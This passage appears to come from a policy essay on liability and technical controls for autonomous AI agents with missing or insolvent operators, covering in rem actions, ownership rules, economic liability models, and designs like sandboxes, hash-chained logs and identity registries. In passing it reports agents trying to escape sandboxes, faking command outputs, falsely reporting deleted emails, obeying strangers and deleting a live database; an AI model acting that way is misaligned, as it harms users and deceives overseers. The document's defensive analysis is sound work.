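| Money in an exchange or payment account | The company that holds the account | Proving that the account is the agent's |
| Digital dollars issued by a company | The issuer, by freezing them | The agent may already have swapped them for a currency with no issuer |
| Cryptocurrency in its own wallet | Anyone who has the wallet's secret key | The key may be inside secure hardware |
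| Prepaid computing | The host | The agent may soon use it up |
| Its running program and notes | The host | Other copies may exist, and few people would pay for this one |
| A web address | The company that registered it | It may be worth very little |

Courts can already act against some digital property without treating software as a person. American trademark law lets a company sue an infringing domain name if it cannot find the registrant. The US government regularly sues property that it connects with crime, and the defendant in one 2020 case was "Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin". In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an English judge froze bitcoin that an insurer had paid to unidentified hackers.

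Unlike software, a ship is in one place at a time and is usually worth a lot of money. An agent might have copies with ten hosts in six countries, and a court may stop a copy that did not cause the harm. English law sometimes lets a claimant arrest a different ship with the same owner. A similar rule for agents could treat copies that share a wallet as one defendant, but it would not cover copies with separate wallets.

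An arrest also works less well when nobody wants the property back. If no owner appears, nobody will provide security or dispute a false claim. A dishonest claimant could blame an ownerless agent for an invented loss and collect the contents of its wallet. A court would have to examine the evidence itself or appoint a lawyer to argue the other side.

Leibo and colleagues recognise that the agent must be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, contact it and impose consequences on it. They suggest registering agents with a trusted authority or giving each one a cryptographic address. A ship's registered name and number are hard to change, but an agent that can open a new wallet in a second would need an address it could not abandon.

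### Finding an owner for an orphan AI

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan proposes giving the agent a new owner instead of suing it. Fagan's main concern is tax. An automated newsletter could keep selling subscriptions and paying its bills after every record of its owner had disappeared. A tax-preparation program with no known owner might pay no tax and so undercut its competitors. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent created by another agent without human instructions. Fagan replies that old rules of property law can assign it an owner.

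If investigators can trace the AI to an originator, Fagan would usually apply **accession**, under which something new belongs to the owner of the thing it came from, as a calf belongs to the cow's owner. Fagan would also apply it to an untraceable AI on a physical server that only one person or company uses. For an untraceable AI on a big cloud provider's machines, Fagan prefers **first possession**, the rule that lets a hunter keep a captured wild animal. The first person to gain decrypted access to the AI and take custody of it would own it. When an AI is not worth the trouble of capturing, a government or charity could pay a **bounty**.

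A new owner could shut the agent down or supervise it, and victims of later harm would have someone to sue. The proposal does less for people the agent has already hurt. Few people would want to capture an agent with large debts if those claims followed it, but if the claims disappeared, the captor would get the wallet and the victims would get nothing. The shipping procedure avoids this by paying creditors from the sale before the buyer takes over. A bounty programme could do the same by requiring captors to hand the wallet to a court in return for a fixed reward.

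First possession could also encourage break-ins. "Decrypted access" to somebody else's running agent is close to what Morris was convicted of, unless the captor knows that the agent has no owner. A bounty hunter could easily have mistaken MJ Rathbun for an ownerless agent before its operator came forward. A waiting period with public notice, like the one for an arrested ship, would reduce this risk. Under the server rule, an agent might copy itself onto a stranger's computer, and the stranger should not have to answer for an agent they did not install.

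### Limited legal personality

Qu and colleagues discuss giving a self-sovereign agent a limited legal identity. People could sue it, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside in advance to cover harm. The agent would not gain human-like rights. They recommend combining powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds with continued liability for people who materially helped deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

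Some version of this may be possible without new legislation. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write rules that let software run it, and then resign as its only member, leaving the software in effect controlling a legal person. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and scholars disagree about whether the company's founding agreement can prevent this. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, but these laws do not necessarily stop software from directing an ordinary company.

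### The objection that personhood protects the makers

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because a company has people who represent and direct it. In 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

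Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make the fullest version of the argument in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They warn that people would use artificial persons to avoid liability, and that victims might be unable to enforce a judgment against the machine. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin and which collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts. Because the council was a separate legal person, Britain's highest court held in 1989 that its creditors could not make the member governments pay. If software could also be a legal person, a company might deploy a risky trading agent, take the profits and hope to leave the agent with the debts.

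Qu and colleagues share this concern, so they would keep the people behind an agent liable. If the agent were only an additional defendant, its maker would gain no protection. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice lawmakers would have to resist later pressure to change the rule. Once agents could be sued, the companies that build them would have good reason to ask for a cap on their own liability, and legislatures sometimes grant such requests, as they did with limited liability for shareholders.

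The open letter's point about human beings is weaker against a truly ownerless agent, because no living person directs it who could be sued instead. Leibo and colleagues would also separate the parts of personhood, so that a court could sanction an agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. That works for voting, but it is harder to separate paying compensation from owning property. An agent that owns nothing can't pay, and letting it own property gives its maker somewhere to put money out of creditors' reach.

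The action in rem avoids some of this trouble because the ship is itself the asset, rather than an owner of assets, and the court sells it for whatever it will fetch. A court could treat an agent's wallet the same way, without recognising the agent as the wallet's owner. In both cases, lawmakers would still need to state that the action does not replace claims against people. For ownerless agents, this seems safer than personhood and offers most of the same benefit, because either way the victim can collect only what the agent holds.

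### An agent with nothing to seize

An agent may have very little money. The hypothetical blogging agent described earlier would have a surplus of $76 a week if the price of its model halved. At that rate, it would need about five years to pay a $20,000 judgment, if the court let it keep working and its surplus never fell. Shutting it down would protect other people but end the payments.

A developer could also deliberately keep too little money in an agent's wallet to pay damages. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the agent keeps a private wallet for its running costs and sends part of any surplus above a set limit to a wallet it shares with its developer. Suppose the limit is $500 and the agent sends everything above it. If the agent earns $50,000 more than its costs in a year and then harms someone, a victim who sues only the agent would find at most $500 in its private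 wallet, because the rest would have gone to the shared wallet or the developer. Holding whoever profited liable would reach most of the money, if investigators could identify that person.

When the agent has few assets and nobody has profited, neither suing it in rem nor giving it legal personality can compensate the victims. A court could still order the hosts to stop the agent if it can identify them and has power over them. Compensation would have to come from a bond or insurance arranged before the harm. An operator who hides their identity is unlikely to arrange either voluntarily, so requiring a bond or insurance would work only if hosts refused to run agents without one.

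## Economic models of liability when the wrongdoer may not be found or cannot pay

Bonds and insurance pay victims after harm has occurred. Economists who study accidents care at least as much about what people do beforehand, because an operator who expects never to pay has little financial reason to be careful.

### When care is worth its cost

The economist Steven Shavell developed much of this theory and set out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Someone whose activity might harm others spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

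x + p(x)h

Learned Hand's test for negligence makes the same comparison for a single precaution.

Suppose an AI agent could do $1,000,000 of damage to strangers. Its operator can cut the probability of that damage from 5% to 1% by spending $15,000 on care, such as restricting the agent's permissions and paying someone to check its work. The spending is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $40,000, from $50,000 to $10,000.

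Both main liability rules lead the operator to take this care, as long as victims can always find the operator and the operator can pay. Under strict liability, the operator expects to pay $50,000 without care and $25,000 with it ($15,000 for the care and $10,000 in expected damages). Under negligence, a careful operator owes no damages, so it pays only the $15,000 for care instead of an expected $50,000.

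People run risky agents more often under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose each use of an agent earns the operator $20,000 before the costs of care and harm. Under negligence, a careful operator spends $15,000 on care and makes a $5,000 profit, but strangers bear $10,000 of expected harm, so society loses $5,000. Under strict liability, the operator would bear the full $25,000 and so would not run the agent. Strict liability also encourages care that a court cannot check, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or how attentively an operator reads an agent's logs.

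Victims can often reduce harm too, for instance by keeping backups. If strict liability always compensated them in full, they would have no financial reason to take such precautions, so economists usually pair it with a rule that careless victims lose their claim.

### An operator whom victims rarely find

If victims identify the operator only 30% of the time, an operator under strict liability expects to pay $15,000 without care and $3,000 with it. Care still prevents $40,000 of harm, but it saves the operator only $12,000, less than the $15,000 it costs, so a self-interested operator skips it. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, a careful operator would owe nothing, so care would save the full $15,000 and the operator would break even.

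Courts could make up for the cases where victims never find the operator by awarding higher damages when they do. Dividing the harm by the probability of finding the operator raises damages to about $3.33 million. The operator then expects to pay $50,000 without care and $10,000 with it, the same as if victims always found them. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies extra damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In practice, courts give more weight to how badly the defendant behaved and how rich they are. On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, an operator who rented a server under a false name should pay a multiple of the harm, but one who put their real name on the agent's profile should not.

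A court would need to know how likely operators are to be found, but it sees only those who are. If the true chance were 10% and the court assumed 30%, taking care would save the operator about $13,300, still too little to make care worthwhile. Higher damages also make hiding more valuable. For an operator who takes no care, each percentage point cut from the chance of being found saves $500 at ordinary damages and about $1,670 at the higher ones.

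### An operator who cannot pay

Suppose instead that victims always find the operator, but the operator owns only $200,000. An accident can't cost the operator more than that. Their expected loss under strict liability is $10,000 without care and $2,000 with it, so care saves them $8,000, which is less than it costs, and they skip it. This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Raising damages above $200,000 does not help, because the operator has nothing more to lose.

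| Operator | What care saves them under strict liability | What care saves them under negligence | Is care costing $15,000 worth it to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always found, can pay | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Found 30% of the time, can pay | $12,000 | $15,000 | No under strict liability, a tie under negligence |
| Same, with damages of $3.33 million | $40,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Always found, owns $200,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | No |
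| Same, with damages of $3.33 million | $8,000 | $10,000 | No |

Shavell proved that negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. Taking proper care removes the whole threat of liability under negligence but only reduces it under strict liability. In this example, an operator whom victims always find takes proper care if it has at least $300,000 to lose under negligence, or at least $375,000 under strict liability.

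An operator may be both hard to find and unable to pay. Under strict liability, higher damages deter an operator whom victims find 30% of the time only if that operator has at least $1.25 million to lose, and few hobbyists have that much. Operators can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. In a discussion of the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026), one commenter pointed out that an individual could set up a company just to run an AI and absorb the liability.

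### Making hosts and developers pay

An operator who can't be found or can't pay often depends on companies that can be identified and have the money to pay. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties with some control over the person who causes the harm. The law professor Reinier Kraakman wrote in 1986 about gatekeepers, who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing their help. Shavell's example of a gatekeeper is an architect who won't certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake. For an AI agent, the gatekeeper could be a host, a payment company or a developer that sells access to its model.

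If the host had to pay the $1,000,000, the operator's care would be worth $40,000 to the host, which could demand it as a condition of service. But suppose one customer in a hundred runs an agent like this, and the host must check every customer to find out which. Making that customer take care is worth $25,000 after subtracting the cost of the care, so checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $250 per customer. An automated identity check would probably cost less than that, but a close human review of each customer's setup would probably cost more.

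Holding gatekeepers such as hosts liable adds lawsuits, and companies have to spend money working out their exposure before they sign a contract. A host will pass its costs on to customers, which leaves a poor operator with even fewer assets to lose in a lawsuit. Operators can also avoid the gatekeeper by running an open-weight model at home.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Sharing strict liability among several companies can also weaken their incentive to take precautions. Suppose four companies each owe a quarter of the damage, and only one of them can take the $15,000 precaution. It would bear the whole cost but save only $10,000 in expected damages, so it would not take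 the precaution. Under negligence, a company that left out its precaution while the others took theirs would owe the full $1,000,000. Shavell therefore prefers negligence when several parties act independently. Another solution is to make one party strictly liable for all the damage, as the no-fault forum post proposes for whoever deploys the AI.

Sometimes victims know only that an agent used one of several models. Suppose an agent causes $1 million in harm, and there is a 60% chance that it used company A's model, a 30% chance that it used B's and a 10% chance that it used C's. Courts traditionally hold a company liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, so A would pay everything and the others nothing. Under proportional liability, they would pay $600,000, $300,000 and $100,000, which gives all three a reason to take care. Courts sometimes use market shares as a rough estimate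 of these probabilities. Market shares would be a poor estimate for AI agents if some models are much more dangerous than others, and Gray Swan found large differences in how often models cheat in tests.

### Bonds, insurance and levies

A bond can work even if nobody knows who the operator is. If a host holds $1,000,000 of the operator's money and the victim can prove which agent did the damage, the victim gets paid and the operator bears the loss. But an operator who owns $200,000 can't post that much. A bond of $375,000 would be enough to make care worthwhile under strict liability, but would leave the victim $625,000 short. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that such requirements can shut out people with little money whose activities are worth more than the harm they risk.

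Insurance costs much less up front. A fair premium for full cover would be $50,000 without care and $10,000 with it, so an operator will take care if its insurer can see whether it does. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured operator has no financial reason to take care. Shavell found that compulsory insurance could then make people less careful than having no insurance. Few operators with $200,000 would buy insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the cover would be for losses they would never have to pay themselves. Most American states require drivers to have liability insurance.

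A levy equal to the expected harm would also be affordable. The operator would pay $50,000 in advance if it took no care, or $10,000 if it did, whether or not anything went wrong. A host could collect the levy from an anonymous customer, and the money could go into a fund for victims. But the authority setting the levy would have to know the probability of harm beforehand, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to measure harm that has already happened.

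### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Even the richest AI companies are judgment-proof against a big enough catastrophe. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three sets of safety measures for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm.

| Cost of safety measures | Risk of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
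|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the $200 million measures, but the developer does best with the $10 million ones because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a reason to choose either of the safer options, since more care improves its chances with a jury. This is right about the $50 million measures if a court would accept them as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50 million instead of expecting to lose $60 million, which is the $10 million for the cheapest measures plus $50 million in expected liability. But on these figures, the $200 million measures would leave the developer worse off whatever a court decided, because they cost more than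 that $60 million.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the goal is for the amount companies expect to pay to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

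Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $20 million. It also creates a 10% chance of a related accident whose damages the developer could pay. If a court added $200 million to the damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay $20 million for the catastrophic risk. The arithmetic is the same as for the operator whom victims rarely find, since the court awards higher damages in the cases it can reach to make up for the others.

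The defendant must still be able to pay the $200 million. Weil would therefore also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The proposal targets companies that train and deploy advanced AI, and it would have little effect on a hobbyist with $200,000.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil concedes this in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make the extra damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small accidents also reduces the risk of catastrophe. In a post for LawAI, Weil adds that the method works less well for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

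Estimating the chance of catastrophe is a bigger problem. If experts put it anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the punitive damages in this example could range from $2 billion down to $20 million. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Ball also thinks that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

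### Whether liability discourages safety research

This section has so far assumed that the developer knows the risk. In reality it has to investigate, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage this. Test results can help victims prove that a model caused their harm, and can show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Regulators in other industries push companies to test anyway, but AI has no comparable regime, and society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

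Suppose the developer in the original example could face the $1,000,000 claim but doesn't know about the danger. A $5,000 test would reveal it and show which precaution to take. Victims have a 20% chance of proving that the model caused the harm if the developer doesn't run the test, and a 60% chance if the results are on file. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $10,000 in damages. One that tests and takes the $15,000 precaution spends $20,000 and still expects to pay $6,000 in damages, for a total of $26,000. The developer therefore expects to save $16,000 by not testing, even though the test and precaution would prevent $40,000 of harm for $20,000.

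A commenter on the no-fault forum post replies that this is a reason to prefer strict liability, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless has less to fear from evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan only partly agrees. Victims must prove causation under strict liability too, so the developer in the example would still avoid the test. Evidence of serious fault could also lead to punitive damages.

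Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose a harm, or that do not hire independent investigators. In the example, an extra $2,000,000 in damages for failing to test would raise the expected cost of not testing from $10,000 to $30,000, making the test worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts these measures would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate properly.

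In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) discusses giving developers immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose the findings. Developers would no longer have reason to fear their own test results, but they also wouldn't face the threat of damages that encourages them to take care, so much would depend on the quality of the audits. Victims would need another source of money, such as the no-fault compensation schemes that Haykel also describes.

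*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) uses four factors to choose between liability and regulation. Two of them, inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit, favour regulation when the operator is missing. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), by contrast, rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. Regulators would also have to find a missing operator, so in practice the rules would probably fall on hosts and developers.

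### Whether courts would impose strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. But Calo expects negligence law to push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

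American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. That requirement makes strict liability for AI agents less likely as more people use them, even if total harm grows. State legislatures could instruct courts to apply strict liability to certain AI harms, as Weil suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

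How much this matters depends on what negligence can cover. Weil argues that negligence can't hold a developer liable when its model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone. That seems a good answer when the developer knew that a serious risk remained, but it is less helpful when the risk looked small enough to accept, because victims then bear the loss under negligence but not under strict liability.

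### The burden on open-source authors

Liability can also stop people from publishing useful software. Suppose an agent framework is worth $100,000 to its users and earns its author nothing. If the author spends $15,000 on care and $10,000 of expected harm remains, society still gains $75,000. Under strict liability, the author would face $25,000 of costs with no income to cover them. Under a negligence rule, the author would face only the $15,000 cost of care, but that would still put off most volunteers.

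Making only the deployer liable would protect the model's author, but the victim would again depend on an operator who may be missing. It could also give companies a reason to publish their models. As Ramakrishnan points out, a developer that runs its own model can log what users do with it, whereas people harmed through an open model may struggle to prove which model the attacker used. A reasonable compromise is to exempt unpaid volunteers but not companies that release models commercially, as the EU's product directive roughly does.

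Ramakrishnan also notes that publishing a model with hacking skills might sometimes help defenders more than attackers. A court can consider such benefits when deciding whether a release was negligent, but they are irrelevant under strict liability. How AI affects the balance between attack and defence is still an open question.

### What the models assume and what nobody has measured

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell assumed that people are indifferent to risk and that courts cost nothing to run, and he did not consider who ends up richer or poorer. The examples here also assume that operators know the probabilities and choose whatever is cheapest. In practice, courts make mistakes, which can lead people to take more care than is worthwhile to be safe, and operators may never think about being sued. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that the wording of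 an instruction can change people's behaviour even when the money at stake stays the same.

Nobody has measured the main quantities for AI agents, including how often victims can identify the operator, how much money operators have, how much a given precaution reduces the probability of harm, and whether the threat of liability changes what operators and developers do. Incident databases are too incomplete to supply these figures.

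The results also depend on how much the precaution costs. If it cost $5,000 instead of $15,000, both the operator whom victims find 30% of the time and the one with $200,000 would take it under either rule. Several of the precautions missing in the PocketOS case were probably cheap, and companies that were easy to identify still left them out. Raising damages might do little to prevent such carelessness if nobody had considered the risk.

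## Technical designs for tracing and stopping agents

Some careless operators never think about being sued, so the threat of damages won't deter them. Engineers can still limit the harm by restricting what agents can do, whoever runs them. They can also build systems that link an agent to a person responsible for it.

### Limits that work whoever the operator is

An agent with **narrow permissions** can do less damage. If its job is to read a calendar, its credential should not also let it send email or delete files. But agents often inherit all their creator's permissions. A healthcare professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* said that someone with access to patients' records could create an agent and share it with a colleague, who could then use it to reach the records. It is also hard to decide in advance what permissions an agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption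 of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public for advice on this problem. Participants at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop suggested a fixed budget for each run and human approval for high-impact actions.

NVIDIA's open-source program OpenShell enforces limits from outside the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), it runs each agent in a sandbox with no network connection of its own. A separate supervisor program checks every connection the agent tries to open against a written policy, and adds the real password or token only if the policy allows the connection. The agent itself holds only placeholders, which are useless to anyone it sends them to. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox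 freezes the agent. OpenShell would have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if the policy had blocked the agent's access to Railway's servers or to the file containing the token, because that token was real, not a placeholder.

**Separate test and live systems** also need separate credentials, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The separation must withstand an agent that is looking for a way out, as OpenAI's agents were. NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware design, which monitors agents from a separate processor, can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds, but Sentry must first detect the escape.

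Recoverable backups limit the loss when other precautions fail. With a nightly backup, for example, the loss is about a day's work at most. The agent must not hold any credential that can delete the backups, and someone should practise restoring them. Backups can't undo a leak of medical records, so an agent should need a person's approval before it sends such records anywhere.

Investigators need **logs that the agent cannot edit**. OpenAI's agents faked some command outputs, Ash reported deleting an email that still existed, and MJ Rathbun's operator erased the server. A reliable log therefore has to be out of reach of both the agent and its operator. The program that relays the agent's requests can write the entries, and another company can store them. Engineers often chain the entries together so that tampering is visible:

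h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

A hash chain gives each log entry a short fingerprint, computed from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40, every fingerprint from the 40th onwards changes. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison. Chaining doesn't help if the software never recorded the action. The log should also record who sent each instruction and how the system verified the sender, since agents like Ash obey strangers.

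*Agentic Explainability at Scale*, written by employees of the AI governance company Credo AI, reports that 76.1% of 370 executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. 80.2% gave the same rating to software that automatically blocks agents for breaking company policy. These ratings show that companies want these safeguards, but not how many have them.

Expiring permissions are useful when an agent's owner may disappear. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that authorises an agent for a fixed period, names the human owner who issued it, and can be revoked early by that owner. Suppose an owner must renew the credential every seven days and dies the day after a renewal. The agent loses its access six days later, even if nobody has noticed the death. A one-day credential would lapse sooner, but it would also interrupt a legitimate agent whenever its owner took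 a weekend off. The expiry date matters even when an owner revokes the credential, because a service that hasn't received the revocation will accept the credential until it expires.

This safeguard fails if the operator automates the renewals, or if the agent can log in as the operator and renew its own credential. Renewal should therefore require something that software can't easily supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. The agent also keeps its money when its credential expires, so it could keep paying any host that doesn't ask for a credential.

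### China's national identity system for agents

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed tying AI agents to people through identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way for agents to carry their own credentials under the sign-in standards that websites already use. Blycha and colleagues, who summarise this work, object that it links an agent to a user technically without settling who is legally responsible.

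*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese government has built to link agents to verified people while hiding those people's names from the services the agents use. Each agent creates digital signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

1. **Verifying the person.** The operator opens an app from the State Information Center, a government body. The app sends the operator to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks their face. The ministry confirms to the center that the person is real and gives it a reference number, but not a name. Each person does this once, however many agents they run.
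2. **Issuing a credential.** The operator installs a connector program alongside the agent and registers the agent's public key with the center. The center issues a credential confirming that the agent with this key belongs to a verified person.
3. **Signing.** When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it makes a fresh proof from the credential. It can also sign its messages.
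4. **Checking.** The service verifies the proof and keeps a record of it. If the center has revoked the credential, the check fails.
5. **Tracing.** After someone is harmed, a legal authority uses the service's record to identify the agent and compels the center to hand over the reference number. It then compels the ministry to match that number to a name.

| Party | Has the operator's name | Can identify the agent |
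|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Yes | No |
| State Information Center | No | Yes |
| Service that the agent used | No | Yes |
| Legal authority, after compelling both bodies | Yes | Yes |

He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. A thief or a curious employee at either government body could get only half of the link. The system protects operators from companies much better than from the state, since Chinese authorities can compel both bodies. Legal and procedural rules restrict tracing, but no technical barrier would stop an improper request. The system doesn't notify the person traced, and no oversight body can currently combine the two bodies' logs to look for abuse.

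He and colleagues concede that a threshold system would resist abuse better, for example one in which five institutions each hold part of a key and three of them must cooperate to recover a name. They kept the simpler split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way, and a threshold system would have meant rebuilding the service.

Tracing has limits even when it is lawful. If an agent launches others that share its key, a signature identifies the group but not the agent that acted. An agent may also leave no signature if it causes harm without using a service that checks for one. Victims can't look up the operator themselves, so someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, harmed but perhaps without a legal claim, might never learn the operator's name.

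The center can also stop one person's agents from using any service that checks, without learning who the person is. Only authorised government agencies may request this, but He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify or how the operator could appeal.

The system was still in internal testing when the paper appeared in July 2026, and its public launch was due by the end of September. The paper contains no measurements. Yifan He and colleagues promise to report how often authorities use the tracing power, as far as government secrecy rules allow, and warn that a count of zero could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone has joined. Most of them work for institutions involved in the system, and Yifan He's company owns shares in its operator, so they are not neutral.

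### Proving which program ran

A signature shows that someone used the agent's key, but not which program used it or who controlled that program. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to prove both in *Binding Agent ID*. The agent stores its owner's biometric data and checks the operator against it, so that only the owner can activate the agent. The owner registers the agent on a blockchain with a fingerprint of its program. When the agent deals with a stranger, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the registered program ran but does not reveal the program's private contents.

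In their example, one person's agent buys a laptop from a shop's agent. The shop's agent can confirm that the buyer's agent is the registered program, that its owner started it, and that the owner authorised the purchase. The proof would fail if a thief had copied the key into a different program. It would presumably also fail for an agent that had edited its own instructions, as OpenClaw agents can, until the owner registered the new version.

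Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that it verifies a proof in milliseconds. But producing a proof usually takes many times more computing than running the program, which matters for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. The proof also can't show that the owner's instructions were harmless. A fraudster who registers an honest-looking program and gives it a dishonest goal would pass every check, though investigators would still have a verified person to look for.

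The blockchain record is public, so anyone can see which agents share an owner, but it doesn't contain the owner's name. A victim would presumably have to get the name from the institution that verified the owner's identity, and would need a court's help if the institution refused.

### Refusing to register an agent without an owner

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, addresses ownerless agents by proposing an independent public registry in which every registered agent has an identified person or company behind it. The registry would not accept unclear ownership, so an agent set up to act on its own behalf, as Automaton's publicity promises, could not register.

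The owner writes the agent's limits into a legal document that software can also read. A program called the legal interlock compares each proposed action with these limits before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, block it, refer it to a central server or ask the responsible person to decide. For example, a bank's payment agent might make small transfers freely but need approval for a large one. If the agent creates a helper, the helper's credential can be narrower than the agent's but never broader, and revoking the agent's credential also revokes the helper's.

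The document can also require the agent to contact its owner regularly. In one of Blycha and colleagues' examples, an agent must ask its owner five times every 24 hours how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if it gets no answer. If the owner died, the agent's requests would soon go unanswered or its credential would expire, and every participating service would then refuse it. It might still be running on a prepaid server, but it could do much less. As with renewals, this works only if a person answers the requests. If the owner had set up a program to answer them, the agent could keep operating until its credential expired.

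AULA is still mainly a design. It does not yet have a detailed specification of the protocol that agents would use to prove their authority, or a formal account of the attacks that the system should withstand. Researchers are simulating it on a supercomputer in Australia to compare the harm agents cause with and without it, but they have not yet published results or reported how much delay the interlock adds to each action.

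The nearest evidence comes from studies by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, which Blycha and colleagues cite. In one study, they put a fixed set of rules around ten AI models to control which questions the models refused. The rules cut the largest difference between the models' refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, and every model refused more accurately. This supports putting controls outside the model, where they still apply if the operator switches models. But the researchers tested answers to questions, not agents carrying out long tasks, and language models wrote and checked the test questions.

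### What governments ask for

NIST's February 2026 concept paper proposes a project on identifying agents, controlling what they may do, linking them to the people who authorise them and recording their actions. In it, Booth and colleagues ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a human's approval. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The project covers agents that businesses run on their own systems. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, and an agent with a missing operator will usually be of this kind.

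Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four recommendations: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore is also considering a national registry of agents and whether it could adapt the internet's domain name system to track them, according to a November news report that Blycha and colleagues cite.

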